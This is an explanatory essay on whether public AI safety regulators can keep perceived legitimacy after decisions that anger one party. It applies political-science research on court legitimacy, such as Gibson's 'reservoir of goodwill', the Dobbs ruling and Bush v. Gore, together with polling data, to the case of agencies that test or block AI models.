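# Can AI safety regulators keep their legitimacy when their decisions anger one political camp?

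## What legitimacy means, and how it is measured

Several governments now have public bodies that test, investigate or regulate advanced AI systems. Such a body may one day decide that a company's newest model is too dangerous to release, or it may clear a model that many people fear. In a country where two parties distrust each other, either decision can anger one of them. Political scientists have studied other institutions in that position for decades, mainly courts, but also central banks and regulatory agencies. They usually use "legitimacy" to mean perceived legitimacy, which is the public's belief that an institution has the right to make binding decisions, whether or not a given decision pleases them.

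On June 12, 2026, the AI company Anthropic took its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline because the Trump administration had directed it to keep foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic had put Fable 5 on general release earlier that week. According to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), this was the most significant step the US government had yet taken to restrict access to the most advanced AI. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but it objected to how this was done. The directive did not specify the national security concern, and the company wanted a fair and open process, set out in a statute and based on technical facts. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Lawrence (2026) reported that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness"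 in dealing with vulnerabilities. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions at the end of the month, after a review, according to Miller (2026) in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

That dispute was between a company and an administration, but a similar one could easily divide the parties. Suppose a permanent testing agency blocks a model some weeks before an election. One party's leaders cheer, while the other's call the agency captured, meaning it serves the company's rivals, or the president's party, at the public's expense. When the agency blocks another model some months later, do the voters who believed that charge still accept its right to do so?

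### Normative and perceived legitimacy

The word "legitimacy" can refer to what voters believe about an institution or to whether they are right to believe it. James Gibson, a political scientist who has surveyed opinion on the US Supreme Court for decades, distinguished the two in an interview on *Common Law Co-Counsel*, a podcast from the University of Virginia School of Law. Normative legitimacy is a judgment of an institution's actions by some moral or ideological standard. Sociological legitimacy, his term for perceived legitimacy, is what the public thinks of the institution.

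Anthropic's complaint in June was normative, so a lawyer or philosopher could assess it without asking the public. An agency's normative legitimacy can also differ from its perceived legitimacy. Half the country may see an agency with a sound statute and excellent engineers as a tool of one party, and an agency that ignores its own rules may be popular. More perceived legitimacy is not always good, since a public that keeps trusting a careless regulator is making a mistake.

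Researchers who study courts took up perceived legitimacy because courts depend on it. *Are You Talking to Me?* (Williams and Christiani, 2023) cites Alexander Hamilton's remark that the Supreme Court controls neither the sword nor the purse. The Court cannot pay people to accept its rulings and can do little to force them, so it relies on a general belief that it is fit to decide. A regulator has more power, because the law may let it fine a company or take it to court. But elected politicians set its budget and can rewrite its statute, and they can easily attack an agency that half the voters reject. Gibson sees a similar danger for the Court, where a loss of legitimacy feeds demands for term limits or more justices. He also notes that scholars now apply the idea of legitimacy to central banks, transnational courts and even algorithms.

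### Easton's two kinds of support

Most of this research rests on a distinction that the political scientist David Easton drew in *A Systems Analysis of Political Life* (1965) and refined in *A Re-assessment of the Concept of Political Support* (1975). Specific support is approval of how an institution is performing now. Diffuse support is lasting loyalty to the institution that does not depend on liking its latest decisions. *Supremely Polarizing* (Davis and Hitt, 2026) quotes Easton's explanation that diffuse support concerns "what an object is or represents", rather than what it does.

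Specific support does not require much knowledge. People need some sense of what they want and which institution is responsible for providing it, but as Davis and Hitt read Easton, they need not follow particular decisions, and a vague awareness that something is wrong can be enough. People acquire diffuse support partly when young and partly through long experience of the institution. Gibson compares it to loyalty between friends, which usually survives one bad turn but may not survive repeated ones. Writing just after the Watergate scandal, Easton wondered in a footnote whether Americans were moving from distrust of one president to distrust of all presidents. He noted that the change in wording is small but that the change in attitude can be traumatic for a political system.

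A voter who is furious that an AI agency stopped a popular model has withdrawn specific support. If that voter then concludes that no agency should be able to stop models, they have withdrawn diffuse support as well.

Easton held that diffuse support is normally independent of performance in the short run, with two exceptions. Discontent that lasts long enough may wear away even strong attachments, and a sudden shock to people's expectations can reduce loyalty at once. Gibson (2024), in *Do the Effects of Unpopular Supreme Court Rulings Linger?*, describes how the slow erosion might work. People notice an event, judge it and add the judgment to a running tally of how the institution is doing. They may later forget the event, but its effect on the tally remains, and a tally that stays low can eventually reduce diffuse support.

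Researchers disagree about how strongly specific support and legitimacy are linked. Gibson and his collaborators long regarded the link as small at best. Davis and Hitt found a large one in a panel survey from April 2024. With party, education and several other attitudes held constant, respondents with the highest specific support scored 0.62 higher than those with the lowest on a legitimacy scale from 0 to 1. Davis and Hitt argue that earlier work missed this partly because it measured specific support badly, often with a single question. Their survey measured both attitudes at one point in time, so it cannot show which affects the other. It does suggest that, for the Supreme Court at least, specific support and legitimacy are no longer as separate as the older studies implied.

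### How researchers measure diffuse support

A pollster who wants to measure loyalty has to find people who would stand by an institution when it displeases them. The standard method is to offer statements that propose weakening the institution, some of them on the assumption that it keeps making disliked decisions, and to count disagreement as support. Davis and Hitt use six statements about the Supreme Court that are common in this research. In paraphrase:

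- If the Court began to make many decisions that people disagree with, abolishing it might be better.
- The Court should have less of a right to decide certain controversial issues.
- The Court gets too mixed up in politics.
- Justices who keep deciding against what the majority wants should lose their seats.
- The Court should be less independent and pay more attention to what the people want.
- The Court is bound to get mixed up in politics, so there should be stronger means of controlling it.

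Respondents answer on a five-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and Davis and Hitt add up the answers and convert the total to a score between 0 and 1. Gibson uses only the statements on abolition, removal and independence. In his survey of about 1,000 Americans in February 2023, the answers to these three were consistent with one another (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of such consistency with a maximum of 1, was 0.77). The average score was 0.55 overall, 0.50 for Democrats, 0.49 for independents and 0.64 for Republicans.

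The shorter set has an advantage. A person can agree that the Court is too mixed up in politics, which is a judgment on its conduct, and still oppose any attempt to weaken it. The statement on abolition leaves less room to confuse such criticism with a lack of loyalty, because it is about a Court that is making decisions people dislike, and anyone who would still keep that Court is expressing loyalty.

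A pollster could easily adapt these statements for an AI agency, for example by asking whether it would be better to abolish the agency if it blocked many models that people wanted. The answers would be harder to interpret, though. The Supreme Court has a place in the Constitution, whereas Congress creates agencies by ordinary law and may abolish or reshape them. Some people want every federal agency to have less power, whatever it has decided lately. The court scale also treats a wish to make the institution "less independent" as disloyalty, but with an agency, that wish may come from a belief that elected leaders should control regulators. Low scores on that item would therefore mix hostility to the agency with views about how to run a government.

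### Why trust and approval are weaker evidence

Most polls ask only whether people trust an institution, have confidence in it, view it favourably or approve of the job it is doing. These questions are cheap to ask, and pollsters have repeated some of them for decades, which makes them good for showing trends. But the answers to a large extent reflect specific support, meaning satisfaction with what the institution is currently doing.

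The clearest test is *Measuring attitudes toward the United States Supreme Court* (Gibson, Caldeira and Kenyatta Spence, 2003), which used a 2001 national survey to compare answers to the usual question about confidence in the Court's leaders with several measures of legitimacy. Confidence reflected both short-term and long-term judgments, but satisfaction with the Court's current performance had more influence. A job approval question is worded even more like a performance rating. Davis and Hitt add that a single approval question cannot distinguish critics who dislike the rulings but expect the Court to respond to pressure eventually from those who have given up on it.

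Questions about fairness and competence may have the same weakness. In the 1960s W. F. Murphy and J. Tanenhaus defined diffuse support for a court as the belief that it does its work impartially and competently. Easton suspected that they might be measuring specific support instead, which would explain why their results followed people's policy opinions so closely. He also observed, in discussing a study of the Iowa legislature, that resistance to a hated law would not necessarily show low diffuse support for the legislature that passed it.

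How divided by party people appear depends a good deal on the question asked. In Gibson's 2023 survey, people were much more divided by party over the Court's 2022 abortion ruling than over the Court itself. Party identification had a correlation of about 0.5 with opinion of the ruling but only 0.23 with diffuse support for the Court, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A poll that mainly records reactions to recent decisions can therefore make an institution's standing look more partisan than it is. Such a poll can also make it look less partisan than it is, if approval recovers after a change of president but people still believe the agency is a party tool.

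Nearly all the data on regulatory agencies are of this weaker kind. For the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), pollsters have mostly asked about trust, favourability or job performance, and seldom about whether people would abolish the agency or cut its powers. The usual summary of such polls is the partisan gap, the difference in percentage points between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who trust or favour an institution. If Republican trust in the CDC falls by 30 points, Republicans may think the agency has done badly, or they may no longer accept its right to decide, and answers to the trust question alone do not show which. Scholars do not always separate the two either, and *The Underlying Structure of Political Support* notes that researchers often use the various indicators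 interchangeably or inconsistently. A wide partisan gap in trust is therefore a reason to suspect a legitimacy problem, but does not prove that one exists.

### What an AI oversight body can do

How much an AI oversight body needs the public's loyalty depends partly on its powers. The mildest power is testing models, the main work of the US government's centre in the Commerce Department (CAISI, later CAISSI) and of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). A body may also publish its findings, which can embarrass a company without ordering it to do anything. It may advise a minister or department that then makes the decision and takes most of the blame. If the law allows, it may fine companies that break the rules or block a release outright. Some powers fall between these. Ruwitch and Simon reported in *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*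 (2026) that by late June the administration was controlling which companies could use Anthropic's new models, and that OpenAI had agreed to let the administration screen users of a new OpenAI model.

A body without legal powers gives the parties less to fight over, but it needs the companies' consent. According to AP, the executive order that President Trump signed ten days before the June directive provided for government vetting of the most advanced systems for up to a month before release, but participation was voluntary, so a company that doubts the testers can stay away. Consent matters less when a body has the power to block, but every use of that power creates an identifiable loser with a reason to look for political allies. Blocking is therefore the hardest test of diffuse support, and also the one with which there is least experience.

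Scholars disagree about what happens to an institution's legitimacy after such a decision. Their answers fall into five views:

- An institution builds up goodwill over many years, and this carries it through decisions that people dislike.
- People grant legitimacy to institutions whose decisions match their own preferences, and withdraw it as the disappointments mount.
- Partisans judge an institution mainly by which party controls it, and take their lead from party cues, the signals by which a party's leaders tell supporters what to think.
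- Independence from politicians, expert staff and fair procedure can earn acceptance even from people who lose.
- An agency's right to decide comes from elected leaders, so it keeps its legitimacy by answering to them, and loses it when the law shields it from their control.

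## The view that stored goodwill carries an institution through unpopular decisions

James Gibson and Gregory Caldeira describe diffuse support as a "reservoir of goodwill" that an institution fills over many years and draws on when it makes a decision people hate. Gibson said on the University of Virginia School of Law podcast that the reservoir lets an institution perform poorly or decide against people's wishes "and get away with it". For a time, people stop asking whether they got what they wanted. The people who have just lost matter most, since winners rarely question how they won.

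If Gibson and Caldeira are right, an AI agency with enough goodwill could block a popular model and infuriate one party for some months, and that party's voters would still accept its right to decide the next case. Their evidence comes almost entirely from courts, and the argument depends on how courts acquire loyalty.

### How goodwill builds up

Americans first learn about the Supreme Court at school, where they are taught that it stands apart from politics and can overrule a majority when the law requires it. As adults they hear of it mainly through its rulings. Gibson and Caldeira start from the observation that people who like a ruling seldom look for an explanation and credit the Court with good judgment, while people who dislike one do not punish the Court to the same extent. Over many rulings, this bias leaves the Court with more loyalty than its record of pleasing people would justify.

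They attribute the asymmetry to what losers see when paying attention to the Court. News of a ruling comes with black robes, a raised bench, legal language and a temple-like building. In Williams and Christiani's summary of this "positivity theory", people learn from these symbols that a court differs from Congress or the presidency and deserves respect. Even bad news about a court therefore exposes people to symbols that strengthen their loyalty to it.

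Gibson thinks symbols are effective because people do not argue with them. If someone tells him that Russia is a great country, he thinks of twenty reasons why it is not, but a judge's robe gives him nothing to rebut. He remembers CNN covering the 2000 election dispute in Florida as chaos, then reporting in hushed tones from outside the US Supreme Court, as if waiting for the announcement of a new pope.

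*Losing, but Accepting*, an experiment on a nationally representative sample, supports part of this account. It tested whether seeing the robe, the gavel and the courthouse makes people more willing to accept a ruling they dislike. Among people who knew relatively little about the Court, the symbols strengthened the link between supporting the institution and accepting the ruling. The symbols therefore helped turn existing loyalty into acceptance, but they would do little for an institution that people did not already support.

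The theory can hold even if people know that ideology influences judges' rulings. Gibson says that most Americans know this and do not mind, provided the judges seem to be acting on principle. They hate strategic manoeuvring for political gain, which they see in Congress. In *Reconsidering Positivity Theory*, he and Michael Nelson, another political scientist, examine the danger that the Court's symbols may stop protecting it if people come to see it as embroiled in ordinary politics.

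### How support recovers after a shock

Symbols may limit the damage, but courts still lose support over some rulings. Mondak and Smithey (1997), in *The dynamics of public support for the supreme court*, began by asking why these losses had not accumulated. Earlier research had found that reactions to rulings affect later support for the Court, and that negative reactions affect it more than positive ones. An active court should therefore become less popular every year, yet surveys showed that support was high and quite stable.

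Part of Mondak and Smithey's answer is that the Court's decisions agree with public opinion more often than not, so large losses of support are infrequent. The rest is "value-based regeneration", in which support tends to return after a disappointment because people still hold the basic democratic values they connect with the Court. They built a mathematical model on these findings, estimated it, and concluded that a court can be active, and occasionally controversial, without losing its high and stable support.

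Suppose, using invented numbers, that 70% of a group support a court, that each unpopular ruling lowers that support by 10 points, and that the court regains half of the lost ground every year. After one such ruling, support falls to 60%, then recovers to 65% after a year and 67.5% after two. If the court angers the same group every year, support eventually falls to 50% after each ruling and recovers to 60% before the next. If the court regains only a tenth of the lost ground each year, annual unpopular rulings eventually reduce its support to zero. How well goodwill protects an institution therefore depends on how quickly support recovers and how often decisions go against the same group.

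According to Gibson, the recovery happens as people forget, new information arrives and public attention moves on. This is more optimistic than the running tally described earlier, in which people forget an event but its effect on their opinion remains. Both accounts could be true of different events, and telling them apart would take repeated surveys of the same people.

### Bush v. Gore

On December 12, 2000, the Supreme Court ended the recount of presidential votes in Florida, which made George W. Bush president. The conservative justices had sided with Bush and the liberals with Al Gore. The ruling was a strong test of stored goodwill because the losing side could see exactly what it had lost. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in dissent that the clear loser was the nation's confidence in judges as impartial guardians of the law. Dorf (2002) returned to that warning in *Americans’ Faith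 in the Supreme Court–and in the Constitution*, by which time a new survey suggested that the damage had been limited.

The main academic study is by Gibson, Caldeira and Spence (2003), in *The Supreme Court and the US Presidential Election of 2000*. In a survey from early 2001, they found that the Court had lost little if any legitimacy after Bush v. Gore, even among African Americans, who had voted overwhelmingly for Gore. People who thought well of the ruling also tended to be loyal to the Court. Gibson, Caldeira and Spence concluded that loyalty influenced opinion of the ruling more than the reverse, because people who already trusted the Court gave its reasoning the benefit of the doubt. Greater awareness of the Court's activities also tended to reinforce its legitimacy, as positivity theory predicts.

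Polls from the time are consistent with this view. In an ABC News and Washington Post poll on December 10, after the Court had halted the recount but before its final ruling, 58% said their opinion of the Court had not changed, 25% said it was lower and 15% said it was higher. Roll Call's *Counting Votes* (2004), which reports these figures, adds that the Court's standing in Gallup's polling was almost the same in June 2001 as a year earlier. The day after the ruling, 61% of Gore's supporters told Gallup they would accept Bush as the legitimate president, and 36% said they would not.

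Gibson has since made a stronger claim, saying in the podcast interview that five or six studies had found that the ruling raised the Court's legitimacy, even among Democrats and African Americans. Later in the interview he called the increase "maybe a little bit of a boost". The 2003 study supports only the claim that little or no legitimacy was lost. Its causal conclusion also needs some caution, because a survey taken after the ruling cannot measure how loyal the same people were before it.

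The Supreme Court had other advantages in 2000 besides stored goodwill. About half the country liked the result. Gore conceded the next day and told his supporters that he disagreed with the ruling but accepted it. The dispute also could not recur, because nobody would count those votes again to decide the election. An AI agency that blocks a model would probably face a similar case within months, and the losing company and its political allies would have good reason to keep disputing the first decision.

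### Thirty years of stable support

An institution may keep its support after one unpopular ruling by luck, so its record over many years matters more. The best evidence on that record comes from Nelson and Tucker (2020), in *The Stability and Durability of the US Supreme Court’s Legitimacy*. They used a panel survey, which asked the same people the same questions at least twice a year during Barack Obama's last four years as president. The survey included the usual questions about abolishing or weakening the Court, and most people opposed such changes. Nelson said in the Niskanen Center's *How the Supreme Court Shapes (and is Shaped by) its Public Support* (2020) that the overall answers stayed about the same, even though the Court decided cases as divisive as same-sex marriage in those years.

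Individuals did change their minds, and only their ideology predicted how. Nelson's explanation is that the Court's major rulings gave victories to both sides, so the gains and losses in support among conservatives and liberals cancelled out. This somewhat weakens the case for a reservoir of goodwill. Stable overall support could mean that people are deeply loyal to the Court, or that it disappointed each side in turn and never one side for long.

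In Gibson's surveys, support for the Court hardly moved for about thirty years, and it did not change between July and December 2020, despite the bitter fight over Amy Coney Barrett's appointment. He too attributes this to most people winning some cases and losing others, so that the process as a whole seemed fair to them. African Americans were the exception. They strongly supported the Court after its rulings against segregation, but a series of later decisions against their interests wore that loyalty down. Gibson calls people in this position permanent or semi-permanent losers, and he does not expect goodwill to keep them loyal.

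Davis and Hitt (2025), in *Partisan sorting, fatalism, and Supreme Court legitimacy*, partly confirm the older picture. In surveys going back to 2012, they found strong diffuse support for the Court, with few differences between the parties, until 2016, after which it fell steeply among Democrats. Gibson dates the break later, to the 2022 abortion ruling. Nelson noted in 2020 that researchers had only observed a broadly supported Court whose rulings were fairly balanced, and that a more one-sided Court would be a new test.

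### A young court and Brexit

The UK Supreme Court is a useful comparison because it had little time to store goodwill. It opened in 2009, replacing a committee of the House of Lords. On January 24, 2017, it ruled that the government needed Parliament's approval to begin formal talks on leaving the European Union. A tabloid had already called a lower court's judges "enemies of the people" after they ruled the same way.

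Gonzalez-Ocantos and Dinas (2019, *Compensation and Compliance*) began a survey experiment with 3,287 British voters two days after the Supreme Court's decision. One group read a neutral sentence about the ruling. Four other groups each read the same sentence with one added detail: that the Court had refused to give the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish parliaments a say, that the Conservative government had promised to comply, that the Labour opposition had promised to comply, or that the judges had studied at elite universities. Everyone then said whether people should accept the decision as final or try to get it changed.

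In the neutral group, 76% of Remain supporters accepted the ruling, compared with 56% of those who had voted Leave. (The Remain figure includes some people who had not voted in the referendum.) The additions had these effects:

| Added information | Change in acceptance |
|---|---|
| Regional parliaments get no say | Up about 9 points among Leave voters; no overall change among Remain supporters |
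| Conservatives will comply | Up 13 points among Conservative voters; almost no change among Labour voters |
| Labour will comply | Up 8 points among Labour voters and 9 among Conservative voters |
| Judges went to elite universities | No detectable change |

The first addition was a consolation for Leave voters, many of whom feared that the regional parliaments would obstruct Brexit. But it lowered acceptance among Remain supporters in Scotland and Wales, who had now lost twice. The party promises show how much acceptance of a young court can depend on politicians outside it. Labour's promise influenced even Conservative voters, perhaps because people learn more from an opposition party's loyalty than from a government's.

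This is mixed evidence for the reservoir view. More than half of the losers accepted a ruling from a seven-year-old court, more than one would expect if acceptance required decades of goodwill. But the question measured acceptance of one decision, and some respondents may have accepted it only because they knew nobody could appeal. The 20-point gap between the two camps also shows that many people judged the Court's authority partly by the result.

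In a later poll, from April 2019, Sigsworth and Carrington asked 1,436 British adults about the Court itself (*The Brexit battle has reached the U.K. Supreme Court*, 2019). They found that 81% agreed the Court's decisions should be final, and 78% agreed people should comply even when a majority disagrees. Sigsworth and Carrington infer that any serious harm from the attacks was short-lived, although they had no earlier survey for comparison. The Court may also have inherited some of its standing from its predecessor in the House of Lords, which had been Britain's highest court since the nineteenth century.

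### Which of these advantages an agency could acquire

Research suggests that a court needs age, powerful symbols, public familiarity and a link to democratic values to build up goodwill. Age helps mainly by giving an institution time to build a record. As Gonzalez-Ocantos and Dinas describe the theory, support grows as judges hand down prominent rulings that satisfy different groups in turn. A technical agency could build such a record if it applied one standard to many companies and its decisions sometimes disappointed each party. It could not safely choose its targets for political balance, because that is what Gibson says the public hates. The agency would also need to keep the same name and role long enough for people to remember its earlier decisions, and the US testing centre has already changed its name.

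Symbols are easier to acquire, though new ones may be weak. An agency could hold formal public hearings, let the company reply and have named officials read out reasoned decisions. Gibson favours this kind of openness for the Supreme Court and would put cameras all over its building. However, a judge's robe impresses people because they have associated it with impartial judgment since childhood, and an engineer presenting test results has no comparable symbol. The nearest equivalent may be the prestige of science, which the agency could draw on but not control.

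An AI safety agency would find it difficult to become familiar to voters because most testing is technical and some of it has to be secret. Many voters might first hear of the agency on the day it blocked a model. Its leaders could try to become known earlier, as judges do. Williams and Christiani count an average of about 144 public appearances a year by Supreme Court justices between the 2014 and 2019 terms, many of them meant to present the Court as above politics. Their survey experiment found that this message is more effective when it comes from a justice who shares the listener's ideology. They also cite a study in which it had no effect on people who disagreed with the Court's decision. An agency would therefore do better to send out officials whom each party already trusts, before it has a decision to defend.

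The Court's link to democratic values is the hardest to copy. In Mondak and Smithey's theory, support for the Court recovers because people still believe in what it represents. Nearly everyone wants safety, but people can want it and still think that a particular agency is useless. A stronger basis for support would be the principle that powerful companies must obey the same law as everyone else, which voters in both parties could hold whatever they thought of AI. Researchers apply legitimacy theory to central banks, but that is not evidence that support for a central bank recovers as support for a court does.

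### What the view predicts after a ruling on AI

Suppose an established agency with stored goodwill blocks a model, and one party's leaders denounce it. On this view, the agency's approval rating falls among that party's voters, but few of them come to support abolishing it or removing its powers. Those who were loyal to the agency beforehand judge the decision more kindly than those who were not. As attention fades, approval mostly recovers, even though the agency has not reversed its decision.

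The leaders' attacks could still do damage. Nelson and Gibson, in *How does hyperpoliticized rhetoric affect the US Supreme court's legitimacy?*, tested criticism of the Court by Donald Trump and by distinguished law professors, and found that it reduced legitimacy only among people who had confidence in the critic. That is reassuring if the critic has a small following, but when the critic leads a party, the people most likely to believe the attack are also those the decision has just angered. The view also predicts that a second and third decision against the same party would reduce a regulator's legitimacy more than the first, as happened with the Court's legitimacy among African Americans.

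A new agency has had no time to store goodwill, so Gibson and Caldeira's theory gives little reason to expect it to survive a bitter first case unharmed. The theory would be in doubt if the losing party's voters still wanted to abolish an old, familiar agency a year or two after one unpopular decision, but a young agency's collapse would not count against it. To test the theory on either kind of agency, pollsters would have to ask whether people want to abolish the agency or change its powers before its first controversial decision, when many respondents may not yet have heard of it.

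## The view that legitimacy depends on agreeing with the decisions

Gibson expects goodwill to fail only among people who keep losing, but the political scientists Brandon Bartels and Christopher Johnston think loyalty depends on results much more generally. In *On the Ideological Foundations of Supreme Court Legitimacy in the American Public* (2013), they argued that people grant the Supreme Court legitimacy to the extent that they think it shares their politics. If the same holds for regulators, a voter who wants faster AI development and believes an AI agency wants to slow it down will doubt the agency's right to decide, however carefully it tests models.

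### The perceived distance between citizen and court

Earlier studies mostly assumed that the Court was conservative, so they expected ideological discontent to come from liberals. Bartels and Johnston argued that people could reasonably see the Court, given its record, as conservative, moderate or even liberal. A conservative who thinks the Court is liberal feels far from it, while one who thinks it is conservative feels close. If researchers group them together, their opposite reactions partly cancel out, and ideology seems not to matter. Bartels and Johnston therefore measured "subjective ideological disagreement", the mismatch between people's own views and where they think the Court leans. In a national survey, people with a larger mismatch saw the Court as markedly less legitimate, and a survey experiment supported their explanation.

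The Court's 2012 decision to uphold the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law, let Johnston look at this more closely, because a generally conservative court had handed Democrats a major victory. An analysis Johnston co-wrote for the polling firm YouGov divided respondents into thirds by political knowledge. About half of the least knowledgeable third did not know how the Court had ruled, and among them Democrats and Republicans trusted it equally. Among those in that third who did know, Democrats trusted the Court about 20 points more than Republicans did, on a scale from 0 to 100. In the most knowledgeable third, Democrats trusted it 12 points less. Johnston argues that well-informed people knew the Court usually leaned right and did not let one ruling change their minds, whereas the others took the ruling as a sign of its general leaning.

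Johnston (2014) later argued that a ruling's effect on a person depends on whether they have heard of it, whether it changes their view of the Court's leaning, and their own ideology. A weakness in the evidence is that the YouGov questions covered whether the Court gets too mixed up in politics and whether people can trust it to make the right decisions for the country, but not whether they would weaken or abolish it.

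Gibson and Nelson (2015), in *Is the U.S. Supreme Court's legitimacy grounded in performance satisfaction and ideology?*, replied that Bartels and Johnston's claim would transform the idea of legitimacy. Legitimacy is supposed to explain why people accept decisions they dislike, so the idea would lose most of its use if people accepted only decisions they liked. Bartels and Johnston's experiment also implied that displeasure with a single decision could substantially reduce legitimacy, which Gibson and Nelson doubted. When they re-examined how ideology, satisfaction and legitimacy are related, their findings differed sharply from Bartels and Johnston's.

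The dispute has since become partly about measurement. *Measuring Subjective Ideological Disagreement with the US Supreme Court* (2022) tested several common measures of how far people think they are from the Court ideologically, and 40% of respondents rejected the scores they were given. Errors this common make it hard to be confident about how strongly perceived distance affects legitimacy.

Davis and Hitt offer a way to reconcile the two sides. They think reading about one disappointing decision in a survey is unlikely to undo a loyalty that took years to form, so experiments that find no effect are weak evidence about the long run. They argue that legitimacy suffers when disappointments accumulate and follow an existing social division, such as party. That is close to Gibson's own warning about permanent losers. The remaining dispute is whether ordinary disagreement does any harm when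 each side wins some of the time.

By 2022 the US Supreme Court no longer gave each side its share of victories. Jessee, Malhotra and Sen (2022), in *A decade-long longitudinal survey*, asked the public about the policy issues before the Court and compared the answers with the Court's positions. They found that since 2020 the Court had become much more conservative than the public and was now close to the average Republican. Many people had not noticed how far the Court had moved, which made them less willing to support changes to it.

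### The Dobbs ruling

On June 24, 2022, in Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization, the Court overturned Roe v. Wade, the 1973 ruling that had established a constitutional right to abortion. Gibson surveyed Americans the following month and found that 62% disapproved of the decision. He also repeated his three questions on abolition, removal and independence. The share who gave no supportive answers was 31.5% in July 2020, 31.4% in December 2020, 25.5% in March 2021 and 45.0% in July 2022.

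This was a large change in a measure that had seemed almost fixed, though not all of it was hostility. According to WashU, Gibson's university, 19% of respondents would do away with the Court, up 7 points, and another 33% were unsure. The unsure respondents did not express support for the Court, but they may support it again.

Gibson's theory had predicted that the symbols surrounding a ruling would protect the Court, but they did not. In the abstract of "Losing Legitimacy", he attributes this to the moral content of many people's views on abortion and the Court's turn to the right since 2020. He has also cited the extraordinary publicity, which began with the leak of a draft decision, and the loss of a right that Americans had held for almost half a century.

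In the same survey, 64% of those who opposed Dobbs said they would support doing away with the Court if it went on to outlaw abortion in all circumstances, while 28% of those who supported Dobbs said they would if it restored abortion rights. People can make such threats in a survey without having to act on them, but the difference fits Gibson's belief that a second loss is harder to forgive than a first.

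### Gibson's updating model

In February 2023 Gibson repeated the survey to find out whether the damage had lasted. This time, 40.7% of respondents gave no supportive answer. Average support had not changed by a statistically significant amount since July 2022 and was still significantly lower than in July 2020.

Gibson interpreted the results with a model that builds on the running tally described earlier. At first, people's judgment of an event such as Dobbs can directly affect diffuse support. Over time, that judgment becomes part of their specific support and can then affect diffuse support only indirectly. Meanwhile, democratic values such as respect for the rule of law help restore diffuse support, as regeneration theory predicts. Gibson says that an event "lingers" only if it still directly affects diffuse support after he accounts for specific support. He expects few decisions to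 linger, and none to linger for long.

To test this, he used a regression, which estimates how strongly each of several factors predicts an outcome when the others stay constant. Every variable ran from 0 to 1. In the simplest version, among people most aware of Dobbs, those who approved of it most scored 0.23 higher on diffuse support than those who approved least. Among people least aware of it, the gap was 0.08, too small to distinguish from zero. Awareness added 0.15 to the gap, compared with 0.43 in July 2022. The 2023 figure was close to the 0.18 Gibson had found for Amy Coney Barrett's appointment in 2020. When he added party, ideology and personal characteristics to the regression, the 2023 figure fell further and was no longer statistically significant.

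Support for the rule of law was a much stronger predictor. People who valued it most scored 0.34 higher on diffuse support than those who valued it least. The same gap was 0.25 for open-mindedness and 0.10 for putting liberty before order. Adding these three values to the regression raised the explained share of variation in diffuse support from 26% to 44%. How close people felt to the Court's ideology, Bartels and Johnston's central variable, made a difference of only 0.07.

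These results do not mean that the Court had recovered. In Gibson's model, a ruling's direct effect can disappear because people have stopped caring or because their anger has become part of a lasting low opinion of the Court. The second explanation seems more likely, since total support had hardly improved. But if people's anger had lowered their specific support, specific support should strongly predict diffuse support, and Gibson's two measures of it had effects of only 0.05 and 0.07. Davis and Hitt found a much stronger link in 2024 using different questions, which suggests that Gibson's measures may have missed much of people's dissatisfaction.

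### What separate surveys miss

Gibson's surveys questioned different people each time, which he calls the most obvious shortcoming of his analysis. Overall support could stay the same between two surveys even if many Democrats stopped supporting the Court and as many Republicans started. He also had no measure of democratic values from July 2022, so he cannot show that Dobbs broke the link between those values and support for the Court, or that the link later returned.

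Timing is another problem, because Gibson's last survey before Dobbs and his first one after it were sixteen months apart. *Favorable views of Supreme Court remain near historic low* (Van Green, 2026) compiles Pew Research Center polls in which the share of Americans with a favourable view of the Court fell from 65% in April 2021 to 54% in January 2022, then to 48% in August 2022. Nearly two-thirds of that fall came before Dobbs, and before the draft opinion leaked. Favourability is closer to specific support than to legitimacy, so Gibson's measure may have changed differently. Still, some of the damage he attributes to Dobbs probably has earlier causes.

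A panel survey can deal with some of these problems. In *Has the Supreme Court become just another political branch?*, Levendusky, Patterson, Margolis and colleagues (2024) used 18 national surveys going back to 2005 and eight waves of a panel that began during the 2020 election campaign, with about 1,200 eligible voters in each of Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. They found little sign that opinion of the Court divided by party before 2022. After the Dobbs abortion decision that year, Democrats and supporters of abortion rights thought much less of the Court, while Republicans and opponents of abortion thought well of it. The division extended to the Court's legitimacy, with Democrats more willing than before to reduce its power and independence. The division was still there in 2023.

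Gibson's panel covered only three swing states, and it can show when people changed their minds but not prove why. But the party split also appeared in the national surveys, so the change is hard to dismiss as an accident of who answered Gibson's questions.

Levendusky and his colleagues are less hopeful than Gibson about democratic values. *'Politicians in Robes'*, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summary of their study, reports that these values and knowledge of the Court no longer protect it as they once did. Davis and Hitt found that people who believed in the rule of law in the abstract gave the Court more diffuse support, while people concerned about actual violations of the rule of law gave it less. In an experiment, they also found that whether a commitment to the rule of law made people accept a ruling depended on whether their own side benefited. The Court can therefore have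 a group of principled critics who are unlikely to support it again, even when values and support are strongly linked on average, as Gibson found in 2023.

### The Court after ruling against President Trump

In its 2025–26 term, the Supreme Court disappointed Republicans by striking down President Trump's global tariffs and his attempt to restrict birthright citizenship. Republican approval of the Court in Gallup's polling fell from 79% in September 2025 to 58% in July 2026 (ABA Journal, *Supreme Court public approval rating hits all-time low*). Overall approval in July was 33%, which *Supreme Court Job Approval Slumps to Record Low* (Jones, 2026) describes as the lowest in Gallup's 26-year trend by a significant margin. By September it was 34% (Chalfant, 2026, *Supreme Court faces sour American public, poll finds*).

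Marquette Law School runs the other regular poll with detailed party figures. *Marquette Law School Poll finds approval of United States Supreme Court declines* (Conway, 2026) gives its results up to September 2026. The table compares them with Gallup's party figures, including those released in July (Gallup, 2026).

| Approval of the Court (%) | Republicans | Independents | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
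| Gallup, July 2025 | 75 | 34 | 11 |
| Gallup, July 2026 | 58 | 35 | 12 |
| Marquette, July 2025 | 81 | 45 | 18 |
| Marquette, July 2026 | 74 | 35 | 22 |
| Marquette, September 2026 | 71 | 36 | 19 |

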